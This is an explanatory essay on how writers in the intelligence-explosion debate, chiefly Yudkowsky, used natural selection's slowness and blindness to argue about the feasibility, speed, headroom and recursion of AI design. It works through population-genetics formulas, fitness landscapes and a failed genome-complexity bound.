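# Evolution as a "blind idiot" designer in the intelligence-explosion debate

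## Natural selection as a search process, and early arguments from its weakness

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human-level minds without a designer. Several writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn conclusions from how natural selection works. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In essays from 2007 onward, he portrayed evolution as a "blind idiot" designer, slow and without a plan. He concluded that the human brain is crude and that deliberate design could far surpass it, perhaps very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson and later critics disputed what follows from evolution's weakness.

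Most parts of the argument are older than those essays. Biologists had described evolution as a poor engineer for decades, and computer scientists had already compared it with human engineering.

### How natural selection works

Natural selection is a change in a population's genes caused by some variants leaving more offspring than others. Copying errors, or mutations, produce new gene variants regardless of what the organism needs. Because offspring inherit their parents' genes, a variant that helps its bearers survive and breed becomes more common over generations.

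The lung is a good example. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist Jacob (1977), following his colleague Ernst Mayr, traces it to certain freshwater fish that lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen. These fish swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the esophagus. Fish with a larger esophagus surface had an advantage, so pouches formed there and, over many generations, enlarged into lungs. Each enlargement spread because it immediately helped the fish that had it, not because it was a step toward an air-breathing land animal.

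This lack of foresight limits what selection can build. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the simplified case of an eye that needs five separate genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene is present in 20 percent of the population, independently of the others, only one animal in 3,125 has the whole eye. A gene that helps only alongside the other four almost never helps, so it does not spread. Complex organs therefore have to evolve in steps, each of which helps by itself, given what is already common in the population.

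One can describe natural selection as a search in which each new genome is a trial design and the number of its surviving offspring is its score. Yudkowsky calls both evolution and intelligence "optimization processes", meaning processes that reliably find rare, highly ranked designs in a large space of possible ones. A "learning algorithm" is a procedure by which a system changes itself in response to experience or data to do better at some task. Brains and artificial neural networks in training both run such procedures. The two kinds of search can be nested. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a slow outer process, such as reproduction and death, that shapes a faster learner inside it. An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines.

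### Four claims that need separate support

The early texts often run together four different claims:

- The feasibility claim: unplanned evolution produced intelligence, so human engineers can too.
- The speed claim: intelligent designers find complex working designs far faster than natural selection does.
- The headroom claim: because a weak search produced the brain, much better designs for learning and thinking are possible.
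- The recursion claim: a designer that can rewrite its own design process will speed up in a way evolution never did.

A toy problem shows how the speed claim can be true while the headroom claim is false. A panel has twenty switches, each on or off, which allows 2^20 settings, or about a million. Each correctly set switch adds a point to the score. A mindless searcher flips a switch at random, keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it if the score falls. Even if all twenty switches start out wrong, this searcher needs only about 72 flips on average to reach the best setting. An engineer who tests the switches in order needs twenty. The engineer is faster but cannot find a better setting than the searcher did.

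In a second panel, the switches are wired in pairs, so that changing one switch of a pair loses a point and changing both gains one. The mindless searcher never gets past the starting position. An engineer who is willing to try two switches together can find ten improvements, so the panel has plenty of headroom. In a third panel, a single setting scores and all the others score nothing. Both the searcher and the engineer then have to search through something like a million settings, and the engineer's intelligence helps very little. The searcher is equally stupid on all three panels, which differ in how the good settings are arranged relative to one another.

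Nobody knew which panel was the right model for intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012), one of the later attempts to formalize the argument, contrasts a world with a smooth path of small improvements up to human-level brains with one where workable algorithms are rare and no such path exists. We cannot infer which world is ours from evolution's weakness alone.

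The other two claims can also be true or false independently. Engineers might match the brain by laboriously copying it, which would make the feasibility claim true even if the brain were already close to the best possible design. Solving a switch panel does not make anyone better at solving panels, so the recursion claim needs a different kind of problem, one whose solution is a better problem-solver.

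### What the biologists supplied

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin wrote that mental and bodily endowments tend to "progress towards perfection", a passage quoted in Discover's *Creating the Creators*. The American biologist George Williams attacked this idea of progress in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that selection favors whichever variant out-reproduces its present rivals, and that nothing in this mechanism implies a general advance toward complexity or intelligence. This matters for the headroom claim because, if intelligence was never a target, selection may have acted on it only incidentally.

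Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer, who makes some kind of workable object out of whatever is lying around. An engineer, he wrote, works from a plan, has materials and machines made for the job and, if competent, gets close to the best that the technology of the day allows. *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution* traces the analogy back to Darwin, who used it to describe how evolution proceeds, whereas Jacob tied it to the imperfection of the results.

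His last example was the human brain. He argued that a new structure, the neocortex, grew over older ones that still govern emotion and basic drives, and that the two were never fully integrated. He compared the result to "adding a jet engine to an old horse cart". Later comparative work has undermined this account of the brain. It found that the supposedly old and new parts evolved together and that other vertebrates have counterparts of the cortex, so the example is weak evidence that the brain is badly designed.

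Parts of Jacob's essay point the other way. He noted that eyes evolved many times, on at least three optical principles, and that the octopus eye works almost exactly like ours although its light-sensitive cells face the opposite way. For eyes, at least, tinkering seems to have found good solutions easily. Jacob also warned against stretching natural selection into a general law of cosmic, cultural or social change, because "the rules of the game differ at each level". Yudkowsky risks some of that stretching by grouping optimization processes into a single category.

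The word "blind" comes from Richard Dawkins. *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) is a reply to the theologian William Paley, who had argued that living things, like watches, must have had a maker. Dawkins answered that natural selection produced them without purpose or foresight. The book is at least as much about how powerful such a process can be. In one demonstration, a small program started from random letters, made copies with errors and kept the copy closest to a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. It reached the line within a few dozen generations, where pure guessing would have needed around 10^40 attempts. Dawkins conceded that the fixed target makes the program unlike real evolution, but it still shows how much a mindless search can do when it keeps partial improvements.

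### Good's explosion and Moravec's engineers

The recursion claim originated separately, outside biology. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage as the source of the idea.

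Good's argument establishes that improvement could continue without people, but not how large the steps would be. If one machine improves on its predecessor by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, and the gains keep halving, improvement continues forever but the total gain levels off at just over a fifth.

Hans Moravec, then a robotics researcher at Stanford, suggested in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that intelligence may be easier to construct than people assume, because capable nervous systems evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses had only a primitive nerve net, yet an octopus can learn to pull the cork from a bowl to reach the lobster inside. This evidence supports a smooth path to the octopus's kind of learning and problem-solving, but it is weaker evidence for a smooth path from there to language and science.

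Moravec's argument rested mainly on the amount of search that design requires. Finding the best assembly of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. With twelve parts and ten candidates for each, there are 10^12 combinations. Designing in stages makes the search much smaller. Four subassemblies of three parts each take about 4,000 trials, plus some overhead for the overall plan, though the product is somewhat bulkier and less efficient than the best possible one. Moravec held that evolution and human technology both have to work this way because both have limited time and resources. So if nature built something, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". He drew an analogy with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible and in which engineers far surpassed them within a few decades of the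 first aircraft.

Moravec also applied the inference in reverse, where it fails. He wrote that if a device is too hard for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in the living world either. But nobody in 1976 could build a bacterium. The principle can hold only if "our technology" means technology at some unspecified later date, and then it gives no timetable.

The essay also claims that human culture, guided by prediction and the exchange of ideas, was developing new capabilities "orders of magnitude faster" than biological evolution. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) later attributed this speed to foresight, because people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection".

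Moravec was ambivalent about how much room for improvement evolution had left. He presumed that physics permits equivalents of human beings that are "vastly smaller and more efficient", which evolution had lacked the time and space to develop. But he also observed that the nervous systems biologists had traced were made of "efficient, clever, assemblies" of neurons, which he explained by noting that surplus tissue uses energy, so selection removes it.

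An early critic of Hans Moravec distinguished between whether human-level AI was feasible and when it would arrive. Moravec estimated that computers were about a million times too slow, that the gap could close in ten years, and that human equivalence might come by the next decade, though it did not arrive in the 1980s. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, the reviewer doubted that the ideas of the time would suffice even with a billion times the processing power. The reviewer added that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", which is a brief version of the headroom claim.

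### Yudkowsky before 2007

Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject, *Staring into the Singularity* (November 1996), opens with the recursion claim. The opening lines, which Papworth (2005) reposted on a blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, start from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky then asks what happens when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". If each doubling takes two years of work as the AIs experience it, and the AIs think twice as fast after each one, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. These add up to four years, after which speed would in theory be infinite.

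The calculation doesn't depend on any premise about evolution, but it does assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' greater speed would only offset the extra work, and speed would keep doubling every two years.

In his early writing on how much room evolution had left for greater intelligence, Yudkowsky gave it more credit than he later did. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, the message that announced the essay, promised to convey the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human", so he assumed that such beings were possible. But the same message introduced a companion piece on what he called Algernon's Law: "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a small genetic change made people smarter without reducing their number of offspring, selection would already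 have spread it. The law rules out simple improvements with no evolutionary disadvantage, but it leaves room for complicated ones, and for simple ones whose disadvantages modern people would gladly accept.

All four claims appear in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky circulated as a draft in 2002 and published as a book chapter in 2007. He calls evolution "the degenerate case of design-and-test where intelligence equals zero". For the feasibility claim, he argues that the problem of designing a general intelligence must be soluble because evolution "did eventually stumble across general intelligence" with no intelligence to guide it, unless some barrier lets 750 megabytes of DNA specify a thinking system but prevents human designers from doing so.

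He bases the speed claim on changes that work only in combination, as on the second switch panel: "For humans, planning coordinated changes is routine; for evolution, impossible." His example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" of DNA to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. He argues that evolution cannot give a spare word a new meaning, because every gene already using that word would go wrong at once. "Impossible" is too strong, since biologists know of several reassigned words. Some are in human mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing bodies, which carry only a few genes of their own. The mitochondrial cases fit his underlying point, because a word is easier to change when fewer genes depend on it.

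The chapter also compares rates of growth. Prefrontal capacity in the human line grew about sixfold in five million years, while computing power, doubling every 18 months, grows by the same factor in 3.9 years. The comparison is of hardware, so it is little evidence of how quickly anyone finds a better design for a mind.

This version of the headroom claim is more specific about evolution's weaknesses than many later ones. Yudkowsky credits evolution with "vast cumulative design pressure", probably more than a programming team could apply to the simpler levels of a mind. He expects the brain to contain a huge number of small optimizations, and he warns people who want to simplify its design that biologists who assume a trait has a function usually turn out to be right. He locates the weakness in the architecture, arguing that deliberate reasoning evolved last and that selection had little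 time to rebuild the older layers around it. He allows 50,000 to 100,000 years for modern humans, though fossil evidence now suggests about 300,000. He adds that if intelligence has a ceiling, it would be "an astonishing coincidence" for it to sit at the level of the first species able to ask the question. This second argument makes some headroom likely even if evolution is a good designer, but it leaves the amount open.

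For the recursion claim, Yudkowsky drew a distinction that became central to the 2008 debate with Hanson. In a "weakly self-improving" process, a fixed improver works on a growing stock of material, as evolution does on genes and human brains do on culture. The stock can grow at an accelerating rate while the improver stays the same. In a "strongly self-improving" process, the gains feed back into the improver. Yudkowsky knew of no example of this in nature. He expected a young AI to be a feeble programmer, with its human builders doing nearly all the work at first. Growth might start slower than exponential and later become faster, and he had "no idea" where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go.

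## The 2007 essays on how slow and blind evolution is

In November 2007 Yudkowsky posted a series of essays about natural selection on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with Robin Hanson. Most of them explain biology to people who think of evolution as a benevolent planner, and AI hardly comes up. But they contain the account of evolution, and most of the numbers, that Yudkowsky used in arguing against Hanson the following year.

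### A creator without a mind

*An Alien God* starts from the conflicts in nature. Foxes look well designed for catching rabbits, and rabbits look well designed for escaping foxes, yet nobody builds a toaster with one part that heats the coils and another that keeps them cold. Yudkowsky explains that each breeding population has its own evolution, in which a gene becomes more common only if its effects produce more copies of it. Rattles spread among rattlesnakes because they helped rattlesnakes, and any benefit to hikers played no part. No "Evolution Fairy" looks over the result and promotes the genes that seem like good ideas. An old elephant starves when its last set of teeth falls out. A gene that made its death painless would leave no fewer copies of itself, but it would leave no more either, so selection would not favor it.

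Yudkowsky wrote that if evolution is a creator, it resembles Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" that the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft placed at the center of everything. The comparison is about evolution's power as well as its stupidity. He judged evolution closer to God than to "pure random entropy", because selection is not random even though mutation is.

His main example of bad design is the human retina. The light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves that carry their signals, and those nerves create a blind spot where they pass out through the retina. In the octopus, as Jacob noted, the cells face the other way. An engineer could turn the cells around and reroute the nerves in the same revision. A mutation that made only one of these changes would blind the animal and disappear, however good the finished redesign might have been.

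The backward retina shows that selection can get stuck, but this arrangement does little harm to vision. Eagles have it and see extremely well. Support cells channel light through the overlying layers, and the light-sensitive cells lie against the tissue that nourishes them.

*Thou Art Godshatter* applies the same reasoning to motivation. Selection favors whatever leaves more copies of a gene, yet people don't care about how many copies they leave, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky argues that early brains could not reason about reproduction, so selection gave them rewards for things that correlated with it, such as eating sweet and fatty food. When human ancestors later became able to plan, an engineer would have replaced the old rewards with the single goal of reproducing. Selection could not change so much at once, so human ancestors used their new ability to plan to pursue the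 old rewards.

The essay is only indirect evidence for the headroom claim, because it concerns what people want rather than how well they think. It also concedes that the engineer's version would have needed knowledge nobody had. Biologists worked out most of the causes of reproductive success in the last century, and without that knowledge an agent trying to maximize copies of its genes would "fall flat on its face".

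Yudkowsky was not conceding anything to creationists, since in his account complex machinery arises in small steps or from older machinery put to a new use. In a modern cell, for example, DNA and proteins are useless without each other, but a related molecule, RNA, can do both jobs badly, so life could have started with RNA and specialized later. In *Stupidity of Evolution*, Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor call it a wonder that "an accidentally occurring optimizer without a brain works at all".

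### How long one good gene takes to spread

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, argued that natural selection, unlike human intelligence, is "simple enough that we can calculate exactly how stupid" it is. He used two textbook formulas. Both concern fixation, the point at which a gene variant has spread to the whole population. They depend on the selection coefficient, s, which is the fractional advantage in offspring that the variant gives its bearers. In a population of N, the time needed is

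Generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

The formula follows from the ratio of bearers to non-bearers, which grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. It starts at about 1 to N, when there is one bearer, and ends at about N to 1, when there is one non-bearer left. So it has to grow by a factor of N², which takes about ln(N²)/s, or 2 ln(N)/s, generations.

For an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 100,000, this gives 23.03/0.03, or about 768 generations. A population five times as large takes only 875, because the growth is exponential. A 1 percent advantage takes 2,763 generations in a population of a million, Yudkowsky's figure for the human population in hunter-gatherer times. He compared the process to Henry Ford selling one car, buying the parts for 1.01 more cars and repeating until he reached a million, with no investors and no imitators.

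The time this takes depends on the length of a generation. For humans, 768 generations take about 19,000 years, but for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, they take less than eleven days.

Most beneficial mutations never spread at all. A new one starts in a single animal, which may die young or fail to pass it on. If the number of copies passed on varies at random around an average of 1.03, about 36 percent of such mutations vanish in the first generation. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the long-run odds in 1927:

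Probability of fixation = 2s

Let p be the chance that the mutation survives for good. The mutation dies out only if the line descended from each copy passed on dies out. If the number of copies passed on follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s, then 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s, so a 3 percent advantage gives the mutation about a 6 percent chance of surviving.

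The formula assumes a population of constant size and a mutation that takes effect with a single copy. It also fails for large advantages, since an advantage of 75 percent would give a probability of 150 percent. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* uses the version 1 − e^(−2s), which cannot exceed 100 percent and gives 5.8 percent in Yudkowsky's example.

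The mutation also has to occur in the first place. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation, a particular mutation turns up about once in a hundred generations. Each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of success, so the successful copy takes about 1,700 generations on average to appear, and then another 920 to spread. Most of the delay in this example is the wait for that copy, which gets shorter as the population grows. Ten billion organisms with the same error rate would produce the mutation a hundred times per generation.

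### Genes that depend on other genes

Yudkowsky's next example has two genes. Gene B gives a 5 percent advantage to animals that also carry gene A, and none to the rest. While only 1 percent of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. Once every animal carries A, that chance is 10 percent. He concluded that such genes have to spread one after another. A takes about a thousand generations to spread, B takes another thousand, and then an altered version of A that relies on B follows. After several million years, the species has one new complex adaptation.

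Hanson asked in the comments whether fixation really meant every member of the population. Yudkowsky replied that he believed it did in the equations, and asked him to imagine an eye that needs 100 genes, each independently present in 99 percent of animals. Only 37 percent would have the complete eye. But he conceded that gene B would be under significant selection once half the population carried gene A, and he didn't know offhand how long that would take.

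By the ratio argument, A reaches half the population in half the time it takes to spread through all of it, or 384 generations in the first example, because one to one is the multiplicative midpoint between 1 to N and N to 1. By then B has an average advantage of 2.5 percent and a 5 percent chance of spreading. Overlap of this kind might halve the total time, which would still be very long.

Evolved improvements also stay within the species where they arose. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* points out that if snakes evolve a better venom, foxes and lions get nothing from it. One commenter raised horizontal gene transfer, in which genes pass between organisms other than from parent to offspring. It is common among bacteria and often spreads antibiotic resistance between species, but it is too rare in mammals to make much difference to the evolution of brains.

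### What human designers are said to do better

Yudkowsky contrasted all this with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon. According to the essay, people can do several things that natural selection cannot:

- design a part now because a part they plan to add later will need it;
- change several interdependent parts at the same time;
- learn from a single test;
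- find the place where a problem lies and think about it abstractly;
- choose which changes are worth trying.

Human designers can also post a finished design on the internet for others to copy. At a dinner Yudkowsky attended, the biologist Cynthia Kenyon remarked that a billion years of evolution could not achieve some of what a single graduate student gets done in an hour. Yudkowsky added that evolution was known to have produced a freely rotating wheel only three times. In the comments he named two of the three: the bacterial flagellum and ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's fuel.

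The list is plausible, but it doesn't explain how people do these things. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know, and guessed that scientists didn't either. The example of the programmer's afternoon also leaves out the centuries of mathematics and engineering behind the computer and the programming language. Software is a favorable example too, because people designed it to be easy for people to change.

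Engineers often use selection when they understand a system less well. Biochemists routinely improve proteins by "directed evolution", making many random variants and keeping the best. Commenters on the essay made a related point, that computers can easily run hundreds of generations. Yudkowsky answered that genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution, could compete with people on very small designs but failed at anything larger.

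### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas apply to a single new mutation, starting from its first bearer. But much rapid evolution starts from standing variation, the gene variants already present in a population. A variant that thousands of animals carry is unlikely to disappear by chance, and it has less of the population left to spread through. With a 3 percent advantage, it rises from 20 to 80 percent of the population in about 92 generations.

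Selection also acts on many genes at once, and sexual reproduction combines the results. Recombination, the reshuffling of parental genes when eggs and sperm form, can bring together in one descendant useful variants that began in different families. If each of 50 genes has a useful variant carried by a fifth of the population, the average individual has ten of them, and the chance that a given individual has all 50 is about 1 in 10^35. If selection then makes every variant common, typical descendants will, without any new mutations, have nearly all 50, a combination that never existed before.

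Plant breeders in Illinois have been running something close to this experiment since 1896. Each year they select maize for high or low oil, or for high or low protein. The founding population had 4 to 6 percent oil and 8 to 12 percent protein. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, after 100 generations oil had reached 20 percent in the high-oil lines and fallen to 1 percent in the low-oil lines, while protein had reached 32 percent in the high-protein lines and fallen to 4 percent in the low-protein lines.

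Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, reports that the high lines were still responding to selection after a century. When breeders reversed the direction of selection around generation 50, oil content changed direction too, which showed that plenty of variation remained. Geneticists have traced the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines to at least 50 regions of the genome, and *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* notes that none accounts for more than 2 percent of that difference. Most of the response came from variants in the founding plants, and some came from later mutations.

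Other programs have been faster. Breeders in China raised the oil content of one maize population from 4.71 to 15.55 percent in 18 cycles of selection, according to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*. In a trial that Hill cites, meat chickens of a 2001 strain weighed 3.95 kilograms at eight weeks, against 0.81 kilograms for a 1957 strain raised alongside them. Standing variation also mattered in a long experiment on chicken body weight, where *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* attributes about 40 percent of the response to founding variants confirmed to have spread under selection.

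So 768 generations is not a limit on how fast a species can change. But the maize did not evolve a new organ. It already had the genes for making and storing oil, and selection increased their output. Breeders also select harder than nature usually does, and they can tolerate side effects such as the weak legs and poor fertility that Hill describes in livestock. Standing variation itself accumulated slowly, through mutation over many generations.

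If human intelligence came mostly from enlarging and adjusting brain structures that other apes already had, the maize is a better model than the two-gene example, and selection could have moved quickly. Yudkowsky's arithmetic applies if intelligence instead required many new parts that worked only together.

### Orgel's rule

Leslie Orgel, a British chemist who was among the first to propose that early life ran on RNA, is known for his second rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are," which sounds like the opposite of Yudkowsky's thesis. His first rule is that whenever a natural process is too slow or inefficient, a protein will evolve to improve it.

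Dunitz and Joyce (2013), in *Leslie E. Orgel*, trace the rules to experiments on test-tube evolution. In one, published in 1970, Orgel, Sol Spiegelman and colleagues copied viral RNA in the presence of ethidium bromide, which interferes with copying, and selected for resistance to it. The original RNA could not replicate at 60 micromolar. Its evolved descendants replicated readily at 100, but they now needed the chemical to replicate at their best.

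The Salk Institute (2007), where Orgel worked, describes his second rule as a reply to arguments from ignorance. That reply applies to the headroom claim as well as to creationism, because an engineer who sees no reason for a feature of the brain may have missed the reason.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quoted an argument from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. They argued that because mutations are random, they are not limited to what an engineer could imagine, and evolution can arrive at "subtle solutions that only a superhuman, omniscient engineer could have intentionally designed". Yudkowsky did not address this point about design, and replied instead that the two had taken the wrong side in a different dispute, about whether errors in human reasoning are useful adaptations.

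He conceded that biology was still ahead in places, since people "can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly", and nobody has built one since. A monarch butterfly weighs about half a gram, makes copies of itself from leaves and nectar, and can fly thousands of kilometers to a wintering site it has never seen. Another commenter cited low-power flight and the human brain as evolved designs that beat their technological counterparts.

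Orgel's rule is compatible with the formulas because they measure progress per generation, while the rule describes the accumulated result of billions of years of trials, many of them in parallel. The headroom claim depends on that accumulated result. The mindless searcher on the first switch panel, which was also slow, still reached the best setting.

### Can evolution even reach the nearest peak?

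Biologists picture possible genomes as locations on a fitness landscape. Each genome's neighbors are the genomes one mutation away, and its height is its reproductive success. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve. Biologists had usually assumed that a population reaches a nearby peak fairly quickly if nothing interferes with selection. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, showed that on some landscapes it cannot do so in any feasible amount of time.

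Some of these landscapes have only one peak and a short route to it from every starting point. In an example with six genes, two mutations would be enough to reach the peak, but a population that always takes the fittest available mutation needs 14. Each pair of genes added to the pattern roughly doubles the number of steps. With 120 genes and one step per second, the climb would take longer than the age of the universe.

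A stronger result holds for certain more rugged landscapes, where two mutations can be harmful separately but helpful together. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no evolutionary process can quickly find even a local peak on these landscapes.

This partly supports the headroom claim. If species are often stuck below the nearest peak, even small changes could improve them, and existing designs are further from the best than biologists assumed. But the stronger result covers every efficient search procedure, including ones that plan ahead, so an engineer who had to work on the same landscape would get stuck too. The theorem concerns worst cases, and in practice engineers can switch to other materials or solve an easier problem. Still, even if better designs exist, a more intelligent searcher may not be able to find them.

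Choosing each step more carefully can even make a search slower. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) identifies a class of single-peaked landscapes that a search climbs quickly if it picks at random among the available improvements. On some of them, always picking the largest improvement takes exponentially many steps.

Nobody knows how common hard landscapes are in nature. Kaznatcheev offers candidates, including a yeast gene in which 2 of 207 tested mutations were improvements. This means the natural version was not at a peak. In another yeast gene, none of 981 tested mutations helped.

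Most of the landscapes that biologists have mapped look easier to navigate than the theory allows. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) review such experiments in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* and find that a landscape can be both rugged and broadly accessible. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* reports measurements of nearly 18,000 variants of a short stretch of DNA where a bacterial protein attaches to switch off a gene. The landscape had 2,092 peaks, only 58 of which switched the gene off more strongly than the natural sequence. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports that in simulations of RNA evolution under the natural pairing rules, an average of more than 80 percent of populations reached the highest peak.

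These are landscapes of single molecules or short sequences. Thousands of interacting genes build a brain, and nobody has mapped anything on that scale.

### Which of the four claims the essays support

The essays make a good case that human designers are much faster than natural selection when a design needs many new, interdependent parts and the organism takes years to reproduce. The claim needs these limits because selection can adjust existing traits quickly, and people still rely on it for systems they don't understand well enough to design.

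The essays give much weaker support for the headroom claim. The backward retina and the taste for sugar show that selection leaves particular flaws in place, but they aren't evidence about how the brain learns and reasons, which is what a designed mind would have to improve on. The formulas measure how long selection takes, but not how good the result is.

"Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)" gives the feasibility claim some indirect support. If a process as limited as evolution produced human minds, then building a mind cannot require a builder who already understands how minds work. It might still require a very large number of trials, and the essays don't estimate how many.

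In the 2007 essays, Yudkowsky says almost nothing about recursive self-improvement. The programmer in his example designs better than natural selection does, but the afternoon's work does not change the programmer's own brain. He ended the central essay by promising "more exciting mathematical bounds on evolution", and he then argued that selection can add only about one bit of information to a genome per generation.

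## The attempt to calculate evolution's speed limit, and its failure

Natural selection has been running for about 3.85 billion years, so even if it is a very slow designer, it might have accumulated more good design than people can match. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to answer this objection by calculating how much useful information selection can maintain in a genome. He calculated a maximum of 25 megabytes for a mammal. The calculation failed when he tested it, and later work has put the limits far higher, at least for some kinds of trait.

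### How Yudkowsky arrived at 25 megabytes

The derivation begins by measuring selection in bits. One bit of selection eliminates half the possibilities. Suppose two parents have sixteen children on average. If the population stays the same size, only two of the sixteen go on to reproduce, which is one in eight, or three bits of selection. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, which corresponds to four children per couple. Many mammals have more than four, but many of the offspring die by chance, which does not sort good genes from bad.

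All the genes in the population have to share that one bit. An animal with a variant giving 50 percent more offspring will often out-reproduce an animal that has only a variant giving 1 percent more. Strong selection on one gene therefore weakens selection on the others.

Harmful mutations use up most of this selection, according to an old rule in population genetics, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every embryo carrying it causes one death and disappears, while one that kills only one bearer in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before it kills one. Each new harmful mutation therefore eventually causes about one death, however severe it is, so a DNA letter of slight importance takes as much selection to preserve as a vital one.

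Mammals miscopy about one base in 10^8 per generation. If 10^8 bases matter, each new genome contains about one harmful copying error, and Yudkowsky took this to be the most that one bit of selection could remove. A base is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which gives

10^8 bases × 2 bits per base ÷ 8 bits per byte = 25 million bytes

On this calculation, no more than one in thirty of the human genome's about 3 billion bases could matter, and Yudkowsky thought it "an excellent bet" that nearly all the DNA that looks like junk really is junk. He also concluded that multicellular life had reached the limit within a hundred million generations and had since only replaced old complexity with new. If so, the total amount of design in a genome has not grown in the last 600 million years, the period in which complex brains evolved.

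### Why the simulation disagreed

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the argument. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, whose genomes were random mixes of their parents' genomes, and the fitter half of the children survived. With a 10 percent chance of error per bit, he expected the population to keep ten bits intact. It kept about twenty, and he was "not really sure why".

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program to run faster and tried it with 1,000 individuals and 1,000-bit genomes. At error rates between 3 and 14 percent, the number of good bits varied with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the rate roughly quadrupled the number. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, Yudkowsky's argument implied a limit of 200 good bits, but the simulated population kept about 947 of the 1,000 bits in its genome.

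The result depended on sexual reproduction. When another commenter changed Yudkowsky's program to use asexual reproduction, the population kept 6 bits at an error rate of 10 percent, 12 or 13 at 5 percent, and 27 at 2.5 percent. The number of bits varied inversely with the error rate, as Yudkowsky had expected, but was about 0.6 times what he had predicted.

He mistakenly assumed that each death removes only one mutation. Animals with more harmful mutations are more likely to lose the competition to reproduce, so each death can remove several, according to a summary on the wiki of LessWrong, the site that now hosts the essays. Suppose 1,000 young animals carry an average of 100 harmful mutations each, and generations of mating have scattered the mutations among them at random.

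1. The number per animal varies with a standard deviation of about √100, or 10, so roughly two-thirds of the animals have between 90 and 110.
2. The 500 animals with the most mutations die. The better half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations better than the whole, so the survivors have about 92 mutations each.
3. If the 500 had died at random, the survivors would carry 50,000 mutations in total. They carry 46,000, so each death removed eight more mutations than chance would have.
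4. The population can therefore take in eight new harmful mutations per animal in every generation without getting worse, although only half the young die.

With 10,000 mutations per animal, the standard deviation is 100, and the same death rate removes 80 per animal. The number removed grows with the square root of the number present.

The inverse-square result follows from this. Let L be the number of bases that matter and u the error rate per base, so that each animal receives uL new mutations. If a species can tolerate errors in a small fraction f of those bases, each animal carries fL errors. Selection balances mutation when

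uL = 0.8 √(fL), or L = 0.64 f / u²

With f at 1 percent and u at 10^-8, L is about 6 × 10^13, or about 20,000 times the number of bases in the human genome. For Wei Dai's run at 0.5 percent, the same reasoning gives about 39 bad bits, but the simulation had 53 because mating between two parents restores only part of the variation that selection removes.

Sex makes such a difference because it restores this variation. The survivors of one round of selection resemble one another, but mating reshuffles their mutations, so some children get many and others few. An asexual child is a copy of its parent except for new mutations, most of which are harmful.

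The example is idealized, because exactly the worst half die. It also assumes that animals compete, so that survival depends on having fewer mutations than one's rivals. Suppose instead that each mutation cut an animal's chance of survival by a fixed proportion, whatever its rivals carried. Eight new mutations per generation would leave the average animal with about one three-thousandth of a mutation-free animal's chance, and no mammal could breed fast enough to make up for that. Real selection is somewhere between the two cases.

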